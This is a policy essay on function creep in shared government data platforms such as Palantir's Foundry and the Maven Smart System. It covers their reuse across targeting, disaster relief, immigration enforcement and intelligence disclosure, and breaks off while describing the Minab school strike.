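# Function Creep When One Decision-Support Platform Serves Many Government Purposes

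## What function creep means and what a government data platform does

Function creep is a gradual change in a data system's uses that alters the system's character without anyone having openly decided on it. Governments face a particular form of it when they run very different kinds of work on the same software. The Pentagon adopted the Maven Smart System to identify potential battlefield targets from satellite imagery and location data. In October 2024, the US Army was using it to map closed roads, phone outages and supply needs after Hurricane Helene, according to C4ISRNET's *How the Army is using AI during Hurricane Helene relief* (2024).

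Maven is a decision-support platform, software that gathers data and proposes or ranks options for officials, who formally make the decision. It helped officials decide where to send medical supplies and how many truckloads of water an area needed after the hurricane, and it helps them decide what to strike on a battlefield. It works in much the same way in both settings, putting data from many sources on one screen and picking out what the person in charge probably needs to see. The definition says "formally" because officials don't always control the decision in practice. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) cites a survey by Ben Green of forty-one policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green found that the oversight often gave no meaningful control, and that the human reviewer could lend legitimacy to the output instead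 of correcting it.

These platforms are useful because of data fusion, which joins records from separate sources into one searchable picture of people, places or events. A pharmacy holds a record of a prescription, a laboratory holds a test result and an insurer holds a claim. Each record reveals little on its own, but together they form what *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes as a composite portrait, put together from fragments that the patient never thought of as connected. Once the records are joined, an official with a new question can often answer it without collecting anything new.

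### Koops's definition

Hundreds of publications a year use the term "function creep", mostly without defining it. The usual definition, which the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom repeats, is a gradual widening of use beyond the original purpose. That would also cover many successful inventions. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops tried to improve on this in *The concept of function creep* (2021), defining it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system.

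*Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) reconstructs the early history of the Danish police's DNA database, which is an example of function creep. Denmark set up the database in 2000, mainly to investigate homicide, sexual assault, arson and battery. Nobody had mentioned burglary in the six years of political debate beforehand, and the law did not let the police register burglars. That autumn the police on the island of Bornholm, who had a burglary problem, found a way to use the database for burglaries anyway. A new laboratory technique could extract a DNA profile from saliva on the cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles that burglars tended to leave behind, where the old one had needed visible blood or semen. Although the law kept identified burglars out of the database, it let the police store unidentified profiles from any crime scene.

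So the Bornholm police stored the traces and compared suspects' blood samples with them, without registering the suspects. Early in 2001 one suspect matched four stored traces and eventually faced 44 counts of burglary and theft. Other districts copied the method. By 2004 unidentified profiles from burglaries greatly outnumbered all other profiles in the database combined, and in 2005 parliament changed the law so that the police could register burglars too.

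A change can happen "imperceptibly" without being secret. The Bornholm police publicised their success, but each step was small, and at no step did anyone have to ask whether the database now had a different purpose. Koops lists slowness, invisibility and stealth among the associations of the word "creep", and the Danish change was quite slow but not very stealthy. "Transformative" means that the change is one of kind. Adding burglary looked like adding one more type of crime to the list, but it turned a tool for rare and grave offences into one that mostly held traces from burglaries. "Contestable" means that people could reasonably dispute the change and ought to have had the chance. A contestable change is not necessarily wrong, and many people would consider catching burglars a good use of a DNA database.

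The last part, "proper activity", is the hardest to define. A digital-ethics glossary entry, *function creep*, gives the example of a hammer, whose function is to hit nails even though somebody could crush a skull with it. People agree on what a hammer is for, but the legislature, the agency and the supplier may each have a different idea of what a government data platform is for. The entry rightly raises the question of who decides.

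Koops also has to distinguish function creep from ordinary innovation, since both involve a system doing something new. An earlier version of the paper argued that creep causes concern partly because of the change itself and partly because those involved have not sufficiently recognised that it needs discussion. On this view, a government that announces a drastic new use, argues for it and wins the vote has innovated, even if the new use is a bad one. Calling something function creep is partly a demand for a debate that has not taken place. The hurricane work is a weak example by that standard, because officials briefed reporters about it and DefenseScoop's *U.S. military deploys Maven Smart System for Hurricane Helene disaster response* lists logistics as well as targeting among the tasks Maven's designers had in mind.

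Lawyers may prefer the test in *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems*, which puts function creep at the point where someone redeploys data or tools without clear legal authority or safeguards. This test and Koops's can give different answers. American prescription-monitoring databases began as healthcare tools for prescribers, and state laws then explicitly gave police access to them. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* treats this as function creep, even though the laws authorized it. Under Koops's test, the answer would depend on whether the legislators, and the patients whose records were at stake, understood that a medical tool was becoming an investigative one.

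### Kornweitz's objection

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Arif Kornweitz, who researches AI and humanitarian ethics, argues that the term "function creep" misdescribes the systems people apply it to. Kornweitz says designers build algorithmic systems so that others can repurpose them, which makes taking on new functions a core feature and creep the way such systems operate. Kornweitz adds that treating each new use as an aberration flatters the people in charge, because it implies that they normally have the system under control. Kornweitz also criticizes looking only at what a system does, because a use that is only possible can still have effects if people have reason to fear it. A definition based on changes in a system's activity will miss those effects.

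The disagreement matters for remedies. Koops would have those responsible for the system assess it regularly. If its function has shifted, they would either argue that the shift fits what the system is supposed to do or take steps to make it more acceptable. The legal scholars Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou would go further and build the limits into police software, so that it pauses any request that may not fit the original purpose until a human clears it. Kornweitz doubts that design can control use this way, and adds that a pause can do harm, for instance to someone whose documents an office won't issue until the processing is done.

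Kornweitz seems right about the products. An agency that buys a general data platform should expect someone to propose a second use for it, and would do well to settle in advance who decides. But a system's purpose can come from a statute, a contract or a promise to patients rather than from its software. Even if a hospital system runs on a product that could do many other things, turning it over to the police would still be a change that someone ought to have decided openly. For general-purpose platforms, the "proper activity" is therefore better defined by what the agency has permission to do, since the product's capabilities rule out very little.

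### Four changes under one name

People use "function creep" for at least four different changes. A safeguard against one of them may do nothing about the others.

In the simplest case, an organisation reuses its data for another purpose. In an example from Kornweitz, an employer installs a system to control who enters the premises and later uses it to track attendance. The software and its users stay the same. The definition in *Function creep and privacy*, a Dutch publication, also covers linking, which means connecting data gathered for one function to a system that has another.

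Software can also move to a new use without its data. DefenseScoop reported that after Hurricane Helene the military tried to rely on publicly available data and exclude battlefield data. In such a case, the software still brings with it a way of working, including its designers' assumptions about what a user will want to see first.

An agency may also admit new users. The police gained access to the prescription databases this way, with no change in the data. Denmark's DNA database similarly gained users when European rules let other EU police forces submit a profile and receive an automatic "hit" or "no hit" within 15 minutes.

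The last kind, in which officials attach heavier consequences to the same output, is the hardest to notice because the system need not change. Suppose a model flags families who are likely to lose their homes, and a caseworker offers them help with the rent. If a later rule makes the same flag a reason to investigate a family's benefits, that family is much worse off, even though the data, the software and the users are the same as before.

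Dedyaev, who compared six welfare systems run by American states and counties, argues that the idea of function creep covers systems that do more than they used to, but misses those that keep their role while shifting from supporting people to controlling them. He distinguishes support from control by who bears the consequences of false positives. In Los Angeles County's homelessness-prevention system, the state does. In Michigan's MiDAS, a system for detecting fraud in unemployment benefits, the claimants did. MiDAS falsely accused tens of thousands of them, and reversing the harm took nine years and a $20 million settlement. Because these are separate systems, comparing them illustrates the difference between support and control, but alone does not show a shift from one to the other. Dedyaev thinks the shift is common, and explains that officials can count money saved and violations detected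 within a budget cycle, whereas prevented crises are hard to report. That explanation is plausible, but six cases chosen to trace a mechanism cannot establish how often it operates.

*Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Naarttijärvi, 2022) describes a process closely related to function creep. The purpose of a surveillance power stays largely the same while its protections weaken, generally after someone has argued that the protections made the power ineffective.

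### What two government uses can share

The American company Palantir is the supplier in most documented cases of shared government platforms. Two agencies that both use Palantir may have almost nothing in common or almost everything. There are four degrees of sharing.

When two agencies share a supplier, they pay the same company, possibly for different things. Palantir, for example, sells two main platforms, Foundry and Gotham, which do different work (Techdirt, *How Palantir Is Mapping Everyone's Data For The Government*, 2025). The risk at this level is commercial, because the state comes to depend on one firm.

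When two agencies share software, each runs its own copy of the same product. A design flaw can affect both, but their records stay separate. The hurricane relief work was the first time Maven, which is targeting software, was used on an unclassified network, according to the Army War College's War Room.

A shared installation is one working copy that serves both uses. Access permissions may be all that separates one agency's records from the other's, and an administrator can change a permission far more easily than an engineer can connect two separate systems.

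When two purposes share data, officials working on either one consult the same records, so a clerk's mistake in work for one purpose can affect a decision made for the other.

Buying the same product does not give two agencies a shared database. A health service and an army can be customers of the same firm without any soldier being able to look up a patient. Agencies with different suppliers can still share data by sending each other files.

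Purpose limitation is the legal rule that an organisation that collects data for one purpose may not freely use it for an incompatible one. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation sets this rule for personal data, but what counts as incompatible is not always clear, and police and intelligence agencies can often override the rule on national security grounds.

### The case for reuse

There are good arguments for using one platform for many purposes. The most obvious is cost, since a government that has paid for licences, trained its staff and completed the security checks has reason not to repeat all this for each department. Supporters of AI in public administration also point to earlier help for people at risk, and Dedyaev notes that preliminary assessments of the Los Angeles system found a substantial reduction in homelessness. That result supports using the prediction tool more than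 it supports sharing a platform across agencies.

Separate systems also leave gaps between agencies, which can be expensive to close, as the European DNA network shows. EU governments planned to connect their police databases by August 2011, but many national systems ran on home-grown software that could not communicate with the rest, and replacing it was slow and costly. Bøge and Lauritsen found the network only partly working five years after the deadline. Common software from the start would have avoided some of these problems but not all, because the national DNA profiles overlapped only in part, and the huge increase in comparisons threatened to produce false matches until geneticists agreed on a common standard.

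A shared platform can also save time, which matters most in an emergency. Defence officials told DefenseScoop that with Maven, staff no longer had to track shipments by typing them into spreadsheets, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency could direct food, water and medical supplies in near real time. They also wanted to keep the data links between agencies after the storm so that the next response could use them. They declined to give specific measures of success, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

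Bøge and Lauritsen argue, however, that surveillance does not spread by itself. Somebody has to want a new use, find a law that permits or overlooks it, and make the technology work for it, and the effort can stall at any of these steps. They add that the result need not be bad. For a platform with many purposes, whether the result is bad depends on who checks the whole arrangement when new uses are added separately, how far one wrong record can affect different agencies' decisions, and how much influence the supplier gains over what the state can do.

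## How the software takes on a new use

A government data platform usually takes on a new use when someone adds an application to software that already holds much of the data the application needs. The amount of work depends on how much of the existing platform the application can reuse.

Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in the UK and Europe, gave evidence to MPs in July 2025. The committee's chair suggested that Palantir's software was middleware, which sits on top of an organisation's messy older systems, cleans up their data and gives users a single view. Mosley called this description "spot on" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). The older systems stay in place. A hospital, for example, keeps the system that lists its patients, and the platform reads from it and, where that system allows, writes back to it.

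### The layers of the platform

Connectors form the bottom layer and bring in data from source databases on a schedule or as it changes. Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs*, a technical overview that a language model drafted and Palantir's engineers reviewed, describes ready-made connectors for databases, cloud storage and common business systems. The data usually arrives as tables. Engineers write small programs to clean it, for instance by putting dates into one format. Foundry records which tables went into each result, so someone can trace a figure back to its source.

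The common data model turns each row of these tables into a shared object, such as a person or an address, and each column into a property of that object. Links connect the objects. Palantir calls this layer an ontology, which its *Core concepts* defines as "a categorization of the world". The model also sets out what users may do to an object, so a housing officer can mark a repair as finished and send the change back to the original database.

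This layer matters most for function creep, because an official who wants a list of addresses no longer has to know which database holds them or how it records them. Mosley told MPs that England's National Health Service (NHS) aimed to represent patients, nurses and operating theatres in the same way across the country, while the trusts that run its hospitals could choose very different applications. Using uniform data in varied ways helps hospitals that want to learn from each other, but the uniformity also makes the next use easy to add. Palantir presents this as a selling point, describing the ontology as a foundation for "use cases of all types".

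Before two databases can share a "person" object, someone has to work out which records describe the same person, which is called record matching. This is easy when both databases contain the same identifier, because Foundry can link objects through a shared key. But a tenancy file and a court file often have no number in common, so the software has to compare names, birth dates and addresses, and some of the matches will be wrong. Some systems attach a confidence score, meant to show how far to trust a record or match. ELITE, a Palantir tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to find people to deport, gives one for a person's current address, according to Fortune (2026). ICE and Palantir have declined to say whether ImmigrationOS, another system Palantir is building for the agency, has safeguards against mistaken identity, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

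Permissions determine who can see or change each object, and an audit log records what users do. According to Palantir's *Security Overview*, an installation can hold several "organisations", whose users cannot reach one another's data unless an administrator sets up sharing. Within an organisation, people have roles such as viewer or editor. Administrators can also put markings on sensitive data so that only users with special permission can open it.

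Most officials see Foundry through its applications. Staff can build these in a tool called Workshop, where they assemble screens from tables, maps, forms and buttons without writing much code. An application mostly displays and changes the shared objects, so it doesn't need its own copy of the data. Foundry also has general search and analysis tools that work on any object a user has permission to see, so an official may not need a new application.

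The newest layer lets people ask questions in plain words. Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) connects the shared objects to language models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A chatbot built with AIP can look up objects and, if its builder allows this, change them. Permissions still limit what it can reach, but within those limits it can answer questions that nobody planned for. When every new kind of question needed a new screen, the person who requested the screen and the person who built it each had a chance to ask whether the question was proper.

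### How Foundry, Gotham and AIP differ

Foundry is the general platform for joining and managing data. Gotham is for investigations and operations. Nicole Bennett, a researcher in data governance, explains on Techdirt that Gotham breaks an agency's records into small pieces and connects them, so that an analyst can map a suspect's associates or search for people by a detail as specific as a tattoo. AIP applies language models to the other platforms' data.

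The NHS and armed forces use Foundry, although Bennett describes it as a product for corporations and Gotham as one for governments. Palantir (2024) explains in a white paper on privacy and governance that Foundry underpins AIP and is often the base layer for Gotham as well. Palantir's *Security*, a page of the Gotham documentation, describes much the same system of roles, markings and logs that Foundry has.

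Mosley told MPs that military customers use Foundry alongside Gotham and that data and applications can move between the two seamlessly. Martin Wrigley, an MP who had spent decades designing such systems, found this "profoundly worrying". However, compatible products do not exchange data until someone connects them. Palantir (2026), in a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, wrote that each customer's copy of the software is legally, technically and operationally distinct. Compatibility still removes most of the engineering difficulty of joining installations. If a government ever wanted to connect a health installation to a military one, the main obstacles would be legal and political.

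### An invented example

Suppose a city's housing department keeps its tenants' names and addresses on such a platform and uses them to schedule repairs. The city's enforcement office collects unpaid parking penalties, and many of its letters come back unopened because people have moved. The office asks for an application on the same installation that shows where its debtors live now.

| Layer | What already exists | What the request adds |
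|---|---|---|
| Connectors | Links to the tenancy and repairs databases | A link to the penalties database |
| Common data model | Person, address, tenancy and repair | Penalty, with a link to person |
| Record matching | Matching by tenancy number | Matching by name and date of birth |
| Permissions and logs | Roles for housing staff and a working audit log | Access for enforcement officers |
| Applications | A repairs scheduler | A list and map of debtors |
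| Language model | A chatbot for repairs staff | Permission for it to answer questions about penalties |

The engineers would start by connecting the penalties database and adding "penalty" to the data model. Then they would have to match debtors to tenants. The housing department could rely on tenancy numbers, but a motorist's file doesn't contain one, so the engineers would need a looser matching rule. They would also find that "address" in the housing data means the home for which someone holds a tenancy, even if that person may have been sleeping somewhere else for months. This hardly affects boiler repairs but matters a good deal when the city sends someone to collect a debt.

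Next, an administrator has to give the enforcement officers access. If the two offices are separate organisations on the platform, the administrator has to set up sharing between them. A careful administrator would release the address but not the repair notes, name the officers who may see it, and set a date on which their access ends. Someone then builds the screen with the list and the map. The tenancy database is already connected, its addresses have been cleaned, and the software that draws the map already exists.

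The approvals are a separate matter. Palantir's *Data protection and governance* advises customers to consult the data's owner, involve their legal and compliance teams early, and complete any privacy impact assessment or public notice the law requires before they start. In this city, the head of housing would have to agree to release the addresses. The lawyers would decide whether using the addresses to collect parking penalties is compatible with the purpose for which tenants supplied them, and the city might have to inform the tenants. Palantir also suggests a governance committee, which it says need not be formal, to handle these questions as uses expand.

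All of these people ought to approve the new use, but only the administrator has to act for it to work. The city can set up the platform to send each access request to a named approver, who could be the head of housing or the head of enforcement, and to hold the request until that person clicks a button. The software cannot check that the lawyers have agreed or that the assessment is any good.

### Why each new use costs less than the first

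The shared foundation, which includes the connectors, the data model, the security checks and the training, costs F, and each application costs v. The first use therefore costs F + v, and each later one costs only v. For n uses, a shared platform costs F + nv and separate systems cost n(F + v), so sharing saves (n − 1)F. With made-up figures of £10 million for F and £500,000 for v, five uses cost £12.5 million on one shared platform and £52.5 million on five separate ones.

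This large saving also changes which uses seem worthwhile. No city would spend £10.5 million to recover £1 million in parking penalties. Once the housing department has paid for the platform, the same project costs £500,000 and seems worthwhile, although its benefits haven't changed. The same is true of every project worth more than v but less than F + v. Many of these will be good ideas that no department could have afforded by itself, such as finding elderly tenants who need a visit during a heatwave.

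In practice v also tends to fall, so requests get cheaper as the platform grows, because each new use can draw on work done for earlier ones. Once engineers have connected the penalties database, for example, anyone else who needs it can use the same connection at no extra cost. Palantir also offers a tool called Pilot that generates the objects and screens of a new application from a written description.

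The formula doesn't show that part of F recurs every year for licences and maintenance, or that a use needing entirely new data or stricter security could cost nearly as much as the first. The customer also pays the supplier's price, which need not follow the supplier's costs.

The legal work does not get cheaper in the same way. Somebody still has to decide whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, and this can become harder as the platform combines more sources. If a proper legal review costs £100,000, it is about 1% of the cost of the first use but 20% of the cost of each later one. It may also take longer than building the application. A manager who wants to save time or money will therefore be more tempted to cut the review on the fifth use than on the first, even though the tenants have just as much at stake.

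A shared platform makes it easier to bring in records, whatever their condition, and a decision by ICE fits this logic. In October 2026 the agency cancelled a competition worth $5 million to $10 million for the system that tracks visa screening and moved the system onto Foundry instead (Tang, 2026, *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*). ICE gave no price in its published justification, so it is impossible to tell whether the move saved money. Tang also notes that a 2022 audit of the visa records was still unresolved when ICE decided to move them.

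Sometimes v is close to zero. *ICE Is Reportedly Putting ICE Observers, Protesters in a Palantir Database* (McKay, 2026) describes a lawsuit in Maine in which observers of ICE operations allege that agents of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, compiled dossiers on them. The agents allegedly stored the dossiers in Investigative Case Management, an existing system that Palantir designed and manages. If the allegation is true, the agents may not have needed any new software, because a system for case files can hold a file on anyone. Seven months earlier, Palantir had written to EFF that it was not involved in building any database to track protesters and knew of no such effort. Both accounts could be accurate, because the agents could have used the ordinary case system this way without Palantir building anything new or knowing about it.

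### What access controls and audit logs can do

Most computer systems grant access by role, so any housing officer can read housing records. Palantir also offers purpose-based access controls, which Mosley summed up as "role plus purpose". An administrator creates a container for one purpose, puts in only the data needed for it, and admits only the people who work on it. In the invented city, an officer on the repairs team could see a tenant's phone number and repair history, but after a transfer to penalties would see only the address.

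Staff can apply to join a purpose, and the platform records who approved them and when their access expires. Administrators can add what Palantir calls checkpoints, which stop users before a sensitive action, such as exporting a list, and prompt them for a reason. Depending on the settings, users type an explanation or just tick a box.

These controls can restrict an official quite precisely, but they also provide an orderly way to add uses. An MP asked Mosley whether researchers could access the NHS Federated Data Platform, which runs on Foundry. Mosley said that the platform was mainly for patients' direct care and that, to his knowledge, researchers had no access. But he added that research could "absolutely be one of those purposes" if the data controller, the organisation legally responsible for the data (here usually a hospital trust), allowed it.

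Markings follow the data into any new table derived from it on the platform, whereas row and column filters only limit what a particular user can read and have no effect on later outputs or exports. If the city hid the addresses of women's refuges with a filter alone, a colleague with full access could produce a new table or an export that included them. On some installations, removing a user's download permission does not necessarily prevent downloads if the user can still read the data, and Palantir's *Download controls* recommends asking the company's support staff before relying on this setting. The controls for classified information are off by default, and Palantir's *Classification-based Access Controls* says Palantir must be involved in setting them up. A customer formally in charge of access may therefore need the supplier's help to control it.

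The audit log records who did what and when. Palantir designs it to be append-only, meaning that users can add entries but not alter old ones, and the platform archives the entries within 24 hours. This is very useful if an officer looks up a former partner's address and later denies it. The log is less useful for catching a false reason for the search, such as "penalty collection", because it stores whatever the officer typed. Somebody also has to read the log, and Palantir recommends allowing only people with the right security qualifications to do so, because the entries are sensitive. That limit is sensible, but it prevents tenants from checking who has looked at their records.

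### Whether the controls prevent misuse

Palantir argues that a single well-governed platform makes misuse easier to prevent and detect than the scattered systems it replaces. In its white paper, the company points out that organisations with a patchwork of old and new software struggle to tell reliably how their data is being used. When an office runs on emailed spreadsheets, for example, nobody knows how many copies exist or who has opened them. In evidence to the UK's covid inquiry, which an MP read back to Mosley, Palantir said the NHS had had inflexible access controls and "broken information governance audit trails". Asked whether the NHS platform had loopholes, Mosley said he was very confident that, technically, it could enforce whatever level of assurance was required and then audit it. Palantir was more cautious in its letter to EFF, where it conceded that there is always a risk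 of misuse and presented the logs as a way to investigate it.

The argument is strong for misuse that breaks the rules, such as the officer looking up a former partner, but much weaker when the customer changes the rules. If the city decides that enforcement officers may see tenants' addresses, the access controls will let them. Mosley's evidence supports this, since he told the committee several times that the data controller decides who has access and for what purpose. Function creep usually comes from this kind of rule change, because the officials involved have permission.

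ICE's use of ELITE shows how much the software's safeguards depend on the customer. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that the agency gave new staff access to restricted information in the tool before they had passed their background checks, and that it never published a legally required privacy assessment. Access controls could not keep these staff out, because ICE had given them permission. The law behind the controls can also loosen. *Palantir breaks new ground in algorithmic surveillance and control* (Papers, Please!, 2025), a post from an American civil-liberties campaign, argues that President Trump's executive order on "data silos" tries to abolish purpose limitation within the federal government. If that reading is right, a federal agency could configure its purposes correctly and still use the data for almost anything.

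EFF considers logs useful only if they lead someone to change the software's design, the access rules or the contract. It notes that authoritarian regimes have often kept thorough records of their own abuses. Palantir says it is not building a master database, but EFF argues that the difference between one database and many may not matter to an agent who can search many through one screen. The difference matters somewhat more to an administrator, who can cut off one source without affecting the others.

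Scattered systems gave some unintended protection against function creep because combining them took effort. The enforcement office would have had to persuade the housing department to send it a file, and then pay someone to interpret it. This was a weak safeguard, since it blocked good uses along with bad ones and did not stop a determined official. A platform removes that effort, and its controls replace the lost protection only if the customer uses them to refuse some requests. The controls could even make function creep easier to see than it was before. If the agency published a list of every purpose on the platform, with the date of approval and the name of the person who approved it, legislators and the public would have specific decisions to debate.

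Each NHS trust controls its own records, but an analysis that covers several hospitals has no single controller. Wrigley raised this with Mosley, who replied that the same controls apply to data throughout its life, including to whatever the analysis produces. That answers the technical half of the question, but the trusts and the NHS still have to agree on who sets the rules for the combined result.

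## The Maven Smart System: from targeting to disaster relief, logistics and disclosure review

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 for one fairly narrow job, which was to have AI look through drone video before human analysts did. American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than the military had analysts to watch, and some of it went unwatched. The AI labeled things like vehicles and people, and a human analyst decided what the labels meant.

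*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes between two things that people call Maven. Project Maven is the wider programme, which still develops image-recognition software. The Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of it, is the one that has taken on new uses. It puts the programme's detections on a single map along with many other kinds of data. Google was an early partner in the project but left in 2018 after its employees protested against working on military AI. Palantir replaced it and now builds the platform.

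### From drone video to a single map

Labelling video solved only part of the analysts' problem. Radar, signals intelligence and drone footage came in incompatible formats, and analysts sometimes had to consult printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, recalled in March 2026 that people had spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Those figures are probably a rough impression, but they help explain why the project moved on from images to data fusion. By 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources through Maven. CSIS takes that figure from Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the project, and industry sources told the think tank that the number has since grown significantly.

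The military may have used software of this kind outside combat as early as the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials told Military Times that it had used similar technology for disease surveillance during the pandemic, and to track individuals during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, which ended with the Kabul airlift of August 2021. Tracking evacuees requires records about particular people, which analysing drone video does not. The officials' account is good evidence that the military wanted such software to track people as well as tanks, but weak evidence that it used Maven to do so, because they referred only to similar technology and did not name Maven.

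The Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. By then the system could combine satellite images, radar, mobile phone location data and social media posts. It proposed targets, and officers reviewed them and authorised any response. CSIS quotes an assessment of the 2023–2024 exercises which found that roughly 20 people using Maven could match the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff.

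If the two cells handled the same number of targets, each person in the smaller one handled about a hundred times as many as each person in the larger. This saves a lot of labour, but it also leaves far fewer people who might notice that something is wrong. An exercise is a poor test of whether they would notice, because its organisers generally know what the targets are.

According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg, US forces also used the system in operations to help locate vessels in the Red Sea, rocket launchers in Yemen and possible airstrike targets in Iraq and Syria. Anonymous sources said the United States had also used it to help Ukraine find Russian equipment.

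### Choosing a target on the screen

The Pentagon has demonstrated the targeting process in public. First, image-recognition software finds an object in live satellite or drone video and puts a yellow box around it. A person then has to review the label, and can do so on the same screen. On the map, potential targets are outlined in yellow, while friendly forces and no-strike zones such as schools and hospitals are outlined in blue.

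Suppose the box contains a missile launcher. The user selects it, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other forces that could strike it. The user can compare these options by time to strike, distance and fuel needed. The user then chooses one, orders the strike and watches the effects through drone or satellite feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them by hand.

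A human accepts the label, picks the weapon and gives the order, but only after the software has selected which objects to box and ranked the weapons. The blue outlines also depend on records. A camera can show a building, but the information that it is a school usually comes from a database entry that someone made, perhaps years earlier.

In early tests of its image recognition, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, and it did worse outside deserts, which dominated its training data. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has "by all accounts" improved dramatically since the 2024 assessment, and that features then in development are now in wide use. It supports this with figures for speed and staffing but gives no newer accuracy rate. Even a higher rate would not show that Maven can determine what a building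 is used for, which is a different task from recognising a lorry in a picture.

Maven more recently gained language models through Palantir's AIP. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the government, told Manson that these models can process thousands of detections, find patterns in them over time and help analysts develop courses of action. An anonymous NGA official told her that they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Anthropic's model Claude has done this work, although the company has since fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on the model's use. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

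Palantir's documentation also describes Maven Logic, a tool that lets users build and release new language-model functions without writing code. This makes the next use of Maven more likely to start with a user building a function than with a contract.

### Hurricane relief and military transport

Maven was first used in a hurricane response after Helene hit the southeastern United States in late September 2024. The 18th Airborne Corps was again the unit using it. The affected states had asked for military help under defense support to civil authorities, an arrangement that lets the armed forces work inside the country on request. Maven used mapping data, sensor readings and survey data from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to show which areas help had not yet reached. The military fed this information into FEMA's own dashboard so that the agency could decide where to move supplies.

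The system also tracked soldiers. Military Times does not mention it tracking survivors. On one Monday in October, 7,600 troops from 18 states were working in the region, and their commanders needed to know where they were.

The officials who briefed reporters declined to explain how the relief work might help tune Maven for the battlefield, but one told DefenseScoop that practice outside the military's comfort zone would "naturally enable us to be more effective no matter where we go". That is a reasonable view for a soldier, since armies learn by doing. It also means that hurricane relief can give the operators of a targeting system practice, which the states asking for water and helicopters probably did not have in mind.

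In 2025 Maven reached US Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment around the world. Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025) reports that the command wanted a better picture of conditions in the areas where it operates. The command's intelligence chief said the push had come from General Randall Reed, who had taken command the previous October, and from the operations directorate. NATO bought a version of the system the same year.

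All this brought in many users. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 in May 2025. CSIS puts the more recent number at roughly 80,000, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months, but no published count confirms the estimate.

### Machine-Assisted Disclosure

Before an American officer can give an ally an intelligence report, somebody has to work out which policy covers the report, whether that country may have it, and whether anything has to be taken out. The military calls this process foreign disclosure, and CSIS describes it as notoriously slow and bureaucratic.

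Machine-Assisted Disclosure moves much of this work onto Maven. Palantir's unpublished documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists it among the system's six baseline capabilities, alongside target management and computer vision. Requests to share intelligence go into a central portal, which tracks them and the policies that apply. The portal's policy library runs on a language model, so an officer could presumably ask in ordinary English which rules apply to sending a certain satellite image to a certain ally. At the end of the process, the system automatically sends "releasable products" to partner networks.

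Maven's role in disclosure review depends on who decides that a product is releasable. If a trained disclosure officer reads the policy and makes the ruling, Maven only retrieves and delivers the file, but if the officer mostly accepts the language model's account of the policy, Maven has taken over part of a legal judgement. The documentation's description fits either arrangement, and an office could drift from one to the other in a busy week without changing a setting.

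There is a good case for the tool, because allies fighting alongside American forces may need a warning within minutes, and a review that takes days can cost lives. But an officer who relies on a wrong summary of the rules may hand over something that exposes a source, and nobody can take it back. Disclosure review exists partly to make people think before they share. Reviewers working inside a system that commanders value for its speed may feel more pressure to approve requests, even if the rules don't change.

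### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, and cited five people who said that both the American and Israeli militaries were using Maven. The total after a month was 13,000, according to O'Connor's (2026) Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

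A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. People could have spent longer than that on each target, because many of them work in parallel and planners draw up target lists long before a war. Even so, somebody had to either recheck a very long list in a short time or trust it.

CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without losing analytical rigour. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, disagrees. He told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence and that "mistakes will be made". He also thinks leaders have confused the pace of strikes with progress towards winning. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets, but the war was still going on in late November.

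The published figures can't settle this disagreement in CSIS's favour because they cover targets, users, staff and data sources, but not mistakes. The best evidence on mistakes so far comes from a school in the southern Iranian city of Minab.

### What investigators have found about Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. The school stood next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the two as one site, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance.

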